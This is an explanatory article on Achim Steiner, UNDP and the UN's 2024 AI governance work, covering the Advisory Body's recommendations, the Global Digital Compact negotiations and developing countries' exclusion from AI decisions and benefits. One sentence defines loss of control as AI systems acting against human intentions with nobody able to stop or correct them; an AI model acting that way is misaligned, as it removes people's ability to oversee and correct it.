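# Achim Steiner on Developing Countries and the Global Governance of AI

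## Who is Achim Steiner, and what was the UN deciding about AI in 2024?

Achim Steiner is a German-Brazilian development official who headed the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) from April 2017 to June 2025. In 2024, the UN's 193 member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation whose fifth and last objective concerns artificial intelligence. They adopted it as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future, at the Summit of the Future, a leaders' meeting in New York on 22 and 23 September. The debate was partly about global AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which countries jointly steer how AI is built and used, and whether developing countries would have any say in it. Steiner spoke publicly about these issues but was not one of the decision-makers.

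### Steiner's offices and UNDP's work

Steiner came to UNDP from environmental policy. He had been secretary-general of the World Commission on Dams, then director-general of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, and from 2006 to 2016 executive director of the UN Environment Programme. He then ran the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, for some months before serving two terms as Administrator, the head of UNDP. The closest he came to a technology post was co-chairing, from November 2018, a UN task force on digital finance for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members set for 2030.

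UNDP is the UN's general development agency. It works with governments inside their countries on issues including poverty, public institutions, energy and climate, and it depends on voluntary contributions. Its AI work is also practical. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists an AI Hub for Sustainable Development that UNDP opened in June 2025.

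The Secretary-General nominates UNDP's Administrator after consulting its Executive Board, and the General Assembly confirms the nominee, according to *Secretary-General Appoints Alexander De Croo of Belgium Administrator*, the United Nations notice naming Steiner's successor. The Administrator is therefore an international civil servant. He can tell governments what UNDP's programmes need and what problems they have faced, but he has no vote in the General Assembly and does not negotiate for any state.

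### Who ran the AI process

The UN worked on AI along two tracks in 2024, one of experts and one of diplomats.

The experts sat on the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), which Secretary-General António Guterres convened for twelve months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary for AI, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired it. Its secretariat was based in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, who was also a member.

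Neither Steiner nor UNDP had a documented formal role in the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Steiner is not on the membership list in the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and the terms of reference give UNDP no seat. UNDP was among 44 UN entities that answered a survey about their AI documents in February 2024, and the report suggests it as one of several agencies that might lend staff to a future UN office for AI.

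The President of the General Assembly appointed Sweden and Zambia to facilitate the Compact. Their ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, drafted the text while member states argued over successive versions. By April 2024 the process had included 15 meetings and "deep dives" with over 5,000 participants, according to slides from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024)). At the Carnegie Council days before the summit, Milambo called the process inclusive and transparent, "but it was difficult".

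### The 118 absent countries

In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives that governments had set up outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. This is the report's best-known number. The seven initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

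| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| All | 193 | 118 |

The report counted a country as a party only if the country itself had endorsed the text; belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough. It excluded purely regional schemes and the UN's own texts, namely UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. It describes the seven as prominent, interregional and overlapping in membership, but gives no other criteria for choosing them.

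The choice of initiatives explains part of the result. Only the G7 members were party to all seven, because one of the seven texts is a G7 statement that no other country could sign. The figure of 118 countries party to none is more robust. Dropping the G7 statement would not change it, since the G7 members also joined the other six initiatives. But counting African Union schemes would have removed most of the 48 African countries from that group. Signatures are also an imperfect guide to influence. Another 21 countries were party to exactly one initiative, and the count treats a government that endorsed a finished declaration the same as one that drafted it. Still, the figure shows that by mid-2024 most of Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in the AI texts that richer countries were writing together across regions.

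### Two kinds of exclusion

People who say that developing countries are "excluded" from AI can mean either of two things, and the Advisory Body's report contains both complaints.

*Exclusion from decisions* means having no effective part in setting the rules. The count of 118 is a rough measure of it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* makes the broader complaint that most developing countries have a large stake in AI's future but little influence over its direction.

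*Exclusion from benefits* means lacking the electricity, connections, skills, data or compute to gain from AI. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The Advisory Body's report found that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and only one African country appeared in the top 300. A footnote concedes that this is a proxy, because most such clusters lack the graphics chips that advanced AI needs. The report also found that about half of the leading health care data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. It argued that poorer countries cannot build AI capacity without reliable electricity and internet. The AI divide is the resulting gap between countries that can build, use and profit from AI and those that cannot.

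The two kinds of exclusion often occur together, but a country can face one without the other. A government could sign every declaration on the list and still have a failing power grid, while businesses in a neighbouring country profited from foreign AI models whose rules that country had no say in. Ending exclusion from decisions requires including countries in the bodies that make them, while ending exclusion from benefits mostly requires money.

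### What the Advisory Body proposed

The report made seven recommendations, and four of them bear most directly on developing countries.

The first was an international scientific panel, modeled partly on the UN's climate panel. It would start with 30 to 50 unpaid experts. They would issue a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on using AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. This would give governments without their own research laboratories evidence that did not come from the companies selling AI systems.

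The next proposal was a policy dialogue in which all member states would meet twice a year, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks. They would compare approaches to governing AI, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.

A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated training centres. Public officials would learn how to govern AI there, and researchers in places with too little computing power could get access to computers and training data.

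The global fund was to pay for what the network could not. It was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", but the report cautioned that it was unrealistic to promise poor countries compute that even the richest struggle to get. It estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind, which was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. This was still ambitious by UN standards. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports all kinds of development projects, took in $57.7 million in 2023.

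The remaining three were an exchange for technical standards, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The Advisory Body considered recommending an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but decided against it for the time being. It named conditions that might change its decision, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems. This risk is usually called loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

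### What states accepted and what they weakened

The final report came out only days before the summit, when the Compact's text was nearly settled, but its ideas had reached states earlier. The Advisory Body presented an interim report to member states in January 2024, and by 31 May Guterres (2024), in *Global Coordination, Governance to Build, Safe, Inclusive Artificial Intelligence Accessible to All*, was listing a scientific panel, a structured dialogue and funded capacity-building as the body's recommendations. All three were already in the facilitators' first text, the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April. The fairest way to see how negotiation changed these proposals is to compare that draft with the second revision of 26 June, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev2*, and the version that leaders adopted, the United Nations' *Global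 Digital Compact*.

| | Zero draft, April | Second revision, June | Adopted text, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months; early warning where necessary | Annual reports | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity; no schedule |
| Dialogue | Annual, with experts from government AI safety institutes and others | Annual, among member states | On the margins of existing UN meetings; no frequency |
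| Fund | Secretary-General to set one up, with a $100 million target at launch in 2025 | Secretary-General to set one up; no amount | Secretary-General to develop "voluntary financing options" |
| UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Critical" | "Important" |

States accepted the panel and the dialogue and left the General Assembly to work out how each would function. The commitment was real but looser than the one the facilitators had first drafted.

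The funding proposal was weakened the most. The zero draft's $100 million was already well below what the Advisory Body would ask for in September, and the final Compact names no sum and creates no fund. It only requests options that "take into account" the Advisory Body's idea. The Compact also drops the capacity network as an institution. Instead, it encourages partnerships for training and for access to compute, open models and data, and promises to use existing UN mechanisms.

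The revisions also removed some of the safety language. In the June text, states supported interoperable "norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The adopted version of that commitment refers to sharing best practices and promoting common understanding, although a separate paragraph still calls on standards bodies to uphold safety. *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, an assessment by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, describes successive revisions as making the text increasingly vague to win broad consensus, and the drafts on AI support that description.

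While states weakened the means of addressing exclusion from benefits, they strengthened the language against exclusion from decisions. The zero draft's AI section mentioned inclusive cooperation only in general terms. The adopted text calls for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", and it requires balanced geographic representation on the panel. It also reserves one of the two posts leading the follow-up talks for a developing country.

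In the *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting* on building AI capacity that September, Amina Mohammed called the Compact "the first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI. However, UNESCO's Recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions came earlier. The Compact was new in promising to create standing arrangements for AI at the UN. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so no state can take another to court for ignoring it.

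The Compact's opening paragraphs also limit the whole document to "the non-military domain". Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024), from a service that follows digital policy, listed references to that domain among the notable additions in the June draft. The zero draft had used the phrase for one task of the dialogue, promoting safety standards. The restriction conflicts with the case for including more countries, because the Advisory Body had named the use of AI in armed conflict as one of the subjects that certain regions care about and the major initiatives neglect, and the forum that developing countries gained excludes it.

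The Compact also gives UNDP a role in implementation. The zero draft would have requested UNDP and its sister agencies to support the agreement, particularly in closing digital divides. The adopted text invites them to do so "within their existing mandates". This gave Steiner no new authority over AI or budget for it, but the role fit work that UNDP was set up to do, such as helping governments with digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for functions such as identity and payments that public and private services run on.

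## What has Steiner said about AI and developing countries?

Steiner has spoken about AI only occasionally, often for a sentence or two in a speech on something broader. In September 2024 he presented it as a promising technology that nobody yet understood well. By June 2025 he was warning that it could leave dozens of economies behind, and in 2026 he began to list it among the risks that no country can manage alone. He did not explicitly ask for developing countries to have a say in the rules for AI in any of his main statements over those two years. Much of what he said was about digital technology in general, so a given statement may not be about AI at all.

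His earlier remarks on technology were broader still. According to *Human security versus National security*, an account from the University of Oxford's Changing Global Orders programme, he gave a talk there on 3 November 2023 in which he discussed "the disruptive power of technology and innovation" as one contested area of policy, alongside decarbonisation and reform of the international financial system.

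### Three speeches on 21 September 2024

Steiner spoke three times at "A Digital Future for All", a day of demonstrations and pledges at UN headquarters. UNDP, ITU and the Secretary-General's technology envoy hosted the event the day before the Summit of the Future.

Steiner's remarks opening the event covered digital technologies but did not mention AI. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (morning sessions)* (2024), he called these technologies "the fundamental driver of development this century". He said that UNDP was helping to shape "inclusive digital ecosystems" in over 100 countries, including by advising on national digital strategies, working on shared digital systems, and training officials and citizens. He hoped the day would produce collaborations that let people "shape their own digital future".

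Later that morning he gave a longer speech on digital public infrastructure. He compared identity systems and payment platforms to roads, power lines and water pipes, because many other services depend on them. When a government can confirm someone's identity online, that person can more easily look up health records or start a business. But if the identity system fails to recognise someone, that person may lose access to several services at once. Steiner named privacy, data security and exclusion as the risks for countries that build such systems without proper safeguards.

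Steiner said countries needed commitment, capital and capacity. Commitment meant that governments should care whether a system is safe and fair, as well as whether the cables and devices work. Capital had to cover the infrastructure and, "more importantly", the safeguards, and he thought no government or donor could supply it alone. Capacity meant skilled teams, outside technical support and a civil society strong enough to take part in oversight. He mentioned Brazil, India and Estonia as countries whose digital identity systems had advanced development, but he gave no costs or targets.

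According to Digital Watch's summary of the event, Steiner "stressed the need for AI safeguards to prevent exclusion and protect rights". The transcript does not support this. In the infrastructure speech he used the word "safeguards" repeatedly, but always about digital public infrastructure, and he did not mention AI. "Safeguards should not be optional," he said, because the success of digital public infrastructure depended on them. The transcript has errors, including "multinaturalism", presumably for "multilateralism", but a misheard word cannot explain the discrepancy, because the whole passage is about systems such as digital identity and payments.

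A safeguard for an identity system could be a rule that clinics must treat patients whose fingerprints will not scan, while a safeguard for AI could be a test that a company must run before releasing a model. Steiner may have favoured both, but on that day he argued only for safeguards that protect users of public digital systems.

In Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024), Steiner mentioned AI once, at the end of the afternoon, when he put the teleprompter aside to thank the participants. He described it as something "that to all of us is still somewhat unknown" but said it would be central to people's lives. He also spoke of an "age of possibility" that could turn out well "if we make the right choices", but did not say what the choices were or who should make them. He did not refer to the recommendations that members of the Advisory Body had presented at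 the same session.

### The summit statement of 22 September

Steiner's prepared statement to the summit, UNDP's *UN Summit of the Future* (2024), sets out what UNDP could offer in each of the five areas of the Pact for the Future, the fourth of which is digital technology. He wrote that digital technologies "spread quickly but not evenly", so UNDP would help to advance the Global Digital Compact by working with dozens of countries on their digital plans and by investing in digital public infrastructure. In his one sentence on AI, he promised to support countries in creating a future of "equitable, responsible AI" that brings inclusive growth and innovation.

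Steiner was offering developing countries help. He did not ask for seats or votes for them in AI governance, or mention the scientific panel and the dialogue that leaders were about to create. His support for the Compact implies some support for its call for equal representation, but he did not single that call out. These omissions are weak evidence about his private views, because he had set out to describe UNDP's services and governments had already negotiated the Compact.

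UNDP's article *The choice of sustainable development in the age of AI* (2025), published three months after he left, gives examples of such help from a review of more than 50 AI applications that the agency's teams had developed or supported. With the Global Fund, which finances health programmes, UNDP had supplied portable X-ray machines that use AI to screen for tuberculosis in remote parts of Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and the Pacific. In India, UNDP and the state government of Telangana started an open data platform for climate-resilient farming, which a national development bank now runs. Projects like these can spread the benefits of AI, but they don't give developing countries a larger part in decisions about it.

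### The 2025 Human Development Report

UNDP made AI the theme of its *Human Development Report* for 2025, the last edition under Steiner. The annual report tracks people's freedoms and well-being across countries. The United Nations (2025) reported on 6 May that the gap between rich and poor countries had widened for the fourth year in a row. UN researchers had once expected the world to reach a high level of human development by 2030, and Steiner warned that this milestone "could slip by decades" if the slow progress of 2024 continued.

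That warning was about development in general. On the report's theme, the article quotes only his foreword, where he wrote that the report is not "about technology" but about people and their ability to "reinvent" themselves. This fits the report's main argument that AI reflects and amplifies the values and inequalities of the societies that build it. If that is right, governments can change how AI affects a country through schools, health services and labour policy as well as regulation.

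The report gave a hopeful view of AI, based partly on a survey in which about 60 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their work and to create new opportunities. In countries at low and medium levels of human development, 70 per cent expected it to make them more productive, and two thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year.

UNDP conducted the survey in 21 countries and 36 languages, according to Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*, which covers a later UNDP report that also used the results. Those countries hold about 63 per cent of the world's population. Twenty-one countries can reach that share only if they include both India and China, so the sample leans towards very large countries and is weaker evidence about small, poor ones. The answers about productivity are expectations. They show that people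 in poorer countries want to use AI and think it will help them, which is a reason to worry about access, but they cannot show that AI will help as much as people hope.

In the report, UNDP also called for stronger global cooperation on AI governance, so that AI would not end in "development disappointment". Steiner led the agency and signed the foreword, but the recommendation came from UNDP and its researchers. He did not repeat it in the remarks that the article quotes.

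### The Hamburg Declaration

Steiner's most direct involvement in an AI agreement came in his last weeks at UNDP. The agency had founded the yearly Hamburg Sustainability Conference with Germany's development ministry (BMZ), the city of Hamburg and the Michael Otto Foundation. Steiner welcomed delegates to the first one on 7 October 2024, according to his *The Hamburg Sustainability Conference Opening Remarks* (2024). UNDP and BMZ introduced principles for responsible AI there and spent the following year consulting on them. Researchers at the United Nations University helped develop the text, according to the university's *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs*.

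The result was the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, which its signatories endorsed on 2 June 2025. Its sponsors call it the first global declaration specifically about AI in international development. As BMZ's *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2025) describes it, the signatories promised to

- uphold human rights, protect marginalised communities and combat disinformation;
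- make AI systems use resources more efficiently;
- expand AI education for women and girls;
- support local AI innovation in developing countries.

The Declaration also includes the point that Digital Watch had wrongly credited to Steiner the year before. According to the passage that The Living Library reproduces, without "safeguards throughout the AI value chain", AI may widen inequalities within and between countries. Because the declaration is joint, it is better evidence of what UNDP and its partners agreed than of how Steiner would have put it.

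UNDP, BMZ and more than 40 representatives of governments, companies, civil society and research institutions endorsed it, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Governments stakeholders endorse responsible AI for SDGs*. This group is much narrower than the 193 states that negotiated the Compact, and many of its members are not governments.

The Declaration is best understood as a voluntary pledge. Companies and research institutes cannot join a treaty as states do, and BMZ's announcement mentions no ratification, enforcement or penalties. The announcement does link to a list of individual commitments, so outsiders can at least check whether signatories have kept them.

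In that announcement, Steiner said that AI's potential "remains unrealized for most developing countries" and that the task was to make it benefit "everyone, everywhere, equally". He also discussed AI with reporters at the conference. In Eco-Business' *Saying development doesn’t work is a ridiculous claim*, his fullest published discussion of AI from his time at UNDP, he called the Declaration "a signal" to governments, the technology industry and the public. He wanted to start a debate about how to ensure that AI serves development and is "not weaponized, nor instrumentalized".

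His main argument in the interview was economic. He said AI can transform economies, but countries differ greatly in how much they can invest in it. If markets alone decide who takes part, he argued, the countries with the least to invest will drop out. He called this "economic Darwinism" and thought AI was "far too powerful" a tool to leave to it. He said the world risked leaving behind dozens of countries and hundreds of millions, or even billions, of people. He gave no source for these numbers and did not say how far behind a country would have to fall to be counted.

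As a remedy, he proposed quick investment in digital public infrastructure and for countries to review their own laws, regulations and investment strategies. These are national measures, so a government could carry out all of them while other countries and foreign companies continued to set the international rules. His proposals also did not specifically mention the shortage of compute, which the Advisory Body had documented in more detail than any other shortage, although "investment strategies" could cover it.

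UNDP and BMZ issued a progress report in June 2026, *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026), and that year's conference held a session on the Declaration. At the session, Germany's Bärbel Kofler cited work on AI skills, open-source technology and local languages, according to IISD's *Summary report, 29–30 June 2026* (2026). Her ministry is one of the Declaration's sponsors, so her account of its progress is not independent.

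### Since leaving UNDP

Steiner returned to the Oxford Martin School as a Senior Fellow on 12 January 2026, according to the school's profile of him, *Achim Steiner*. He directs its programme on Security Futures, which studies how climate change, AI, pandemics and other risks affect security. The school's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Security Futures* describes a three-year plan to build a "Security Futures Lab" with partners on five continents.

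Steiner's emphasis changed when he changed jobs. In the Eco-Business interview of June 2025, he named cyberterrorism, pandemics, a deliberate attack with a pathogen and runaway climate change as possible greatest threats of the time. He discussed AI separately, as an opportunity that many countries might miss. Seven months later, in the Oxford Martin School's *Rethinking security in an interconnected age* (2026), he included AI in his account of insecurity. He said that digital systems offered "extraordinary new frontiers", but that AI "systems raise questions about governance, accountability and control".

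Steiner did not explain what he meant by "control". He may have meant loss of control over such systems or, equally, control over the companies that own them. The surrounding sentences are about social media that amplify polarisation and cyberattacks that disable infrastructure.

The interviewer also asked whether one risk concerned him most. Steiner said he was "wary of ranking risks", since what feels existential in one place may feel very different in another. A small change in rainfall can force people in the Sahel off their land, while in Britain the greater danger is short, extreme downpours. He had warned earlier that AI could leave many countries behind, but he had not said that exclusion was the greatest danger AI posed.

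Steiner also chairs the Hamburg Sustainability Conference. When its council appointed him, he spoke of the need for "new trust, new alliances, and new approaches to international cooperation", but his statement, published by MyJoyOnline, does not mention AI. In IISD's summary of the June 2026 conference, he talks about investment in renewable energy and green transport, about young people, and about hope, but not about AI. He may have said more than the summary includes.

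He returned to AI, at least briefly, at a Reuters conference on sustainable business in October 2026. Sustainability Online's *Sustainability needs to be more about business strategy* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the breakdown of international cooperation was making it harder to deal with climate change, AI and future pandemics. He said governments were "dismantling the very architecture that we actually need more than ever". The quotation does not mention AI, so only the reporter's paraphrase connects it to AI.

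His reasoning is consistent with what he had said in January. He argued that risks now cross borders so quickly that no country can protect itself alone, which gives every country a reason to maintain shared institutions. His examples were pandemics, which can circle the globe in days, and cyberattacks that spread from one country's networks to another's banks or power grid. He did not work through an example in which AI causes the damage, or say which institution should deal with it.

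### Who should have a say, and in what?

Steiner often argued for wider participation, but each time he had a particular group and a particular subject in mind.

| Date | Who should take part | In what |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2024 | People everywhere | Shaping "their own digital future" |
| 22 September 2024 | Young people | Decisions about the future, such as climate pledges |
| June 2025 | Countries with little to invest | The AI economy |
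| January 2026 | Citizens, especially younger ones | The debate on security |

Steiner never discussed developing countries and the making of AI rules together. His January 2026 remarks come closest, because they concern decision-making and he counted AI as a security issue. He complained that small circles of experts dominate the security debate and said he wanted to "democratise" it. But he was talking about citizens' influence on security policy, which is separate from whether their government has a seat in international negotiations about AI.

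The Oxford programme plans to go a little further by letting experts from around the world help set the research agenda, because its staff believe most security analysis reflects the assumptions of the institutions that produce it. This would give people in developing countries more influence over research, but not over agreements between governments.

Other people in the same circles have been more direct. In its September 2025 article, UNDP complained of exclusion from decisions, writing that many institutions have limited engagement in "national and global digital policy processes". At the 2026 Hamburg conference, with Steiner in the chair, Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development on the continent, said African countries had an opportunity to shape AI governance from the outset. IISD reports that he also called for new ways to finance AI systems controlled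 by African countries.

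## Is exclusion the main risk from AI?

Exclusion is one of the best-documented dangers AI poses to poorer countries, but nobody has shown that it is the biggest. Steiner did not rank it first in any of his main statements. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist on the Advisory Body, came closer to doing so on 21 September 2024, at the session Steiner helped close. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said the principal global risk is that the digital divide will become an AI divide and split humanity further apart.

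### The argument in five steps

Steiner stated only parts of the argument that exclusion is a grave danger. Other people supplied the rest.

1. Countries need electricity, internet connections, skills and compute to gain from AI. Steiner spoke mainly of money to invest. James Manyika, who co-chaired the Advisory Body, gave a fuller list at the same session, running from broadband and "even electricity" to AI models and compute.
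2. These things are very unevenly spread. Steiner said this about investment, and UN agencies have published figures for most of the others.
3. Countries without them fall behind. This is the "economic Darwinism" that Steiner warned of in June 2025.
4. The few who make the rules make them to suit themselves. Steiner did not say this. UNCTAD comes closest, arguing that technology companies have reason to cooperate with the governments of large markets and less reason to bother with small countries.
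5. Poorer countries therefore need both the means to use AI and a say in its rules. Steiner asked for the means, while the Advisory Body and UNCTAD asked for both.

The argument is weakest where it moves from poverty to powerlessness, since a country can face one kind of exclusion without the other. To connect them, it must assume that those who write the rules neglect countries that are absent. This is plausible but not always true. If a large market requires companies to test their models before release, users in countries that had no part in the rule may be safer too, though they can't count on it.

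Countries can also argue for a say in how AI is governed without appealing to poverty. In its press release on the Advisory Body's final report, the UN warned that a few companies in a few countries could impose AI's effects on most people "without their having any say". That objection is about consent, so it would apply equally to a country that was growing rich from AI.

An invented example illustrates the economic part of the argument. Suppose that AI makes each worker who uses it 10 per cent more productive, and that 60 per cent of workers use it in a rich country and 10 per cent in a poor one. Output rises by 6 per cent in the rich country (0.6 × 10) and by 1 per cent in the poor one (0.1 × 10). The ratio between their incomes rises by about 5 per cent (1.06 / 1.01 ≈ 1.05). If the rich country was 10 times as rich before, it is now about 10.5 times as rich.

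Both countries are better off in this example, so "falling behind" means gaining less, not getting poorer. The ratio also widens only once, and it returns to where it started if the poor country's workers eventually use AI as much as the rich country's do. But if AI brought new gains of this size every year, and the poor country kept missing most of them, the ratio would widen by about 60 per cent in a decade. Much therefore depends on whether poorer countries catch up, and who writes the rules for AI is not part of the calculation.

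### What UNDP and UNCTAD found

*The Next Great Divergence*, published by UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau on 2 December 2025, is the fullest statement of the economic worry. Steiner had left UNDP six months earlier. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* also came out after his speeches of September 2024, so readers can use both reports to test his argument, but he could not have based those speeches on either.

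UNDP's title, *The Next Great Divergence*, refers to the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In slides he prepared under that title as UNDP's chief economist for the region, Schellekens (2025) describes two ways AI could repeat this. One is a capability gap, because richer countries can use AI sooner to improve health care, output and public services. The other is a vulnerability gap, because poorer countries have less money to retrain workers who lose their jobs and may come to rely on foreign AI systems they cannot audit.

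The report's principal author was Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). He and his colleagues drew on existing statistics, such as ITU's data on internet use and a 2023 International Monetary Fund index of how prepared countries are for AI, and then reasoned about how AI would affect countries with such different starting points. UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025) reports that Schellekens said at the launch that the aim was to "map out plausible pathways" and that nobody could predict the effects with certainty. The report is therefore much stronger evidence that countries are unequal now than that AI will make them more unequal.

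The present inequality is large. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, according to an article about UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). UNDP reports that two in three people use AI tools in some high-income countries, compared with close to 5 per cent in many low-income countries. At those rates of use, the gap in the invented example would widen by about 6 per cent.

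Developing countries have nearly 70 per cent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users, according to UNDP, but they also have more than 80 per cent of its people, so someone in a rich country is still about twice as likely to use AI. We can also infer little from UNDP's figure about small, poor countries, since a few very populous developing countries could account for most of those users.

Some of the larger claims need more caution. In *Remarks by Ms Beate Trankmann at the Policy Dialogue on AI*, UNDP's representative in China warned that AI could leave behind 3.7 billion people in Asia and the Pacific, where only 14 per cent use it (Trankmann, 2026). That is roughly everyone in the region who does not use AI yet, including small children and people who could use it but don't want to.

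The evidence on jobs is weaker still. UNDP reports in its article that employment has fallen by about 5 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to a note on Schellekens' slide about young workers, the results rely on US data and should be treated with caution, although the patterns hold more widely. His slides also show that AI changes office work most and leaves manual jobs largely unchanged, which should protect many workers in the poorest countries for some time. The Philippines is more exposed because its call centres serve customers abroad. Foreign companies could replace the call centre workers with AI even if nobody in the Philippines used it.

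Estimates of the gains also vary widely. Schellekens writes of "huge uncertainty" about how much AI will raise productivity, and his slides give gains of 3 to 5 per cent in finance but less than 1 per cent in agriculture. If that is right, a country that depends on farming would gain less than one that depends on finance, even if both used AI equally. The invented example leaves out this difference, so it may understate the problem.

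UNCTAD's evidence is mostly about who controls the technology. Its economists compiled published figures showing that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft held over two thirds of the global cloud market, and that Nvidia had 90 per cent of the graphics processor market in the third quarter of 2024. In 2021, companies around the world spent more than $340 billion on AI. The United States government, excluding the Department of Defense, spent $1.5 billion, and the European Commission $1.1 billion.

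These numbers only partly support the fourth step. They show power moving to companies, and rich governments have lost some of it too. UNCTAD argues that rich governments can still regulate, while smaller and poorer countries may lack the institutions and economic weight to do so. If companies make the important decisions, a developing country could gain full representation at the UN and still have little influence over the models its citizens use.

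UNDP sometimes treats the two kinds of exclusion as one. Its *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025) defines the coming divergence as a gap "between those who shape AI and those who are shaped by it", but the report's headline statistics, on connections, skills and use, measure who benefits from AI rather than who makes decisions about it.

### Do cheap open models close the gap?

The strongest objection to the economic argument is that AI is getting cheap. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. A country that could never afford to train such a model can download one for free.

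An open model still has to run somewhere. At the morning session of 21 September 2024, which Digital Watch transcribed, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared AI to electricity. Appliances are cheap, but power plants and grids are not, and 142 years after the first power plant lit lower Manhattan, 43 per cent of people in Africa still had no electricity. Smith saw the same split between AI applications, which cost little to make, and data centres, which cost billions. Microsoft sells access to data centres, so it suits the company to see them as the bottleneck. Still, the comparison holds for open models, which remove the cost of training but not the cost of chips and power.

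History gives another reason for doubt. Schellekens cites a 2018 study by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who separated how late a technology reaches a country from how intensively people there use it. Over two centuries, new technologies reached poorer countries with ever shorter delays, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they used them grew. Open models are very good at shortening the delay but do much less to increase intensity of use, which also depends on electricity, skills and firms with a reason to adopt the technology.

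Open models could still help a lot in some places. UNDP recommends AI that works offline for countries with weak internet connections, for example to help health workers decide which patients are most urgent. A small open model could do this on a clinic's own laptop, even where the connection is too weak to use a paid service in a distant data centre.

Open models also give users some control. A health ministry can test one in its patients' languages and adapt it, which partly addresses the worry about foreign systems that nobody can audit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, argued at the morning session that people everywhere need to be able to evaluate AI, whether or not they build it. Users' control is still limited, because the developer has already chosen the training data and design and can stop publishing new versions at any time. Releasing a model openly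 can reduce exclusion but also make misuse harder to prevent, because the developer cannot recall the model or stop someone from removing its safeguards.

### How the risks look from different regions

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI surveyed people in many countries about AI's risks and printed the responses as an annex to its final report. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the body, said at the afternoon session that views differed between the global North and South and between men and women. She said people in the South perceived less risk and worried more about the opportunities they might miss. She also thought talk of existential risk had pushed aside older concerns about fairness and rights.

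Artigas gave no figures on stage, and a survey of this kind measures how worried people are, so it cannot show which danger is larger. People may rate a risk low because they hear little about it. Good data on opinion in poorer countries is also scarce. When UNCTAD argued that public opinion should inform AI governance, it used an Ipsos survey and left out countries where the sample might not represent the average citizen. Of the 19 remaining countries, only India and Argentina are usually counted as developing, and none is in Africa.

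Manyika told the session how the preference for opportunity had entered the Advisory Body's work. Its members often discussed "misapplication and misuse" of AI, and several of them, mostly from the global South, asked to add "missed uses", meaning the harm of going without a technology that could transform people's lives. For example, a patient is worse off if their tuberculosis goes undetected because the clinic has no AI to read X-rays, even though no AI system failed or was misused.

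Exclusion is a real harm, but counting it as a risk can also serve the companies that sell AI. Manyika works for Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned of an AI divide that afternoon and urged governments to resist "national protectionist impulses" that could widen it. By that reasoning, a developing country that restricts a foreign AI product makes its own exclusion worse, so concern about who benefits can become an argument against letting countries decide for themselves.

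Alondra Nelson, another member of the Advisory Body, made what she called a "slight push back". She agreed that many people in poorer countries did not want to be left out, but said they had also raised concerns about the climate, the mining of critical minerals and the labour behind training data. These problems affect countries that are already part of the AI industry, at its bottom end, and more inclusion on the same bad terms would not help their miners or data workers.

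UNCTAD makes a similar point about countries that supply content moderation and rare-earth metals but have little part in governance. It argues that if these countries remain absent, the rules may ignore polluted mines and poor working conditions. This is the best evidence for the fourth step, because these are specific problems that the absent countries care about and the others can safely overlook.

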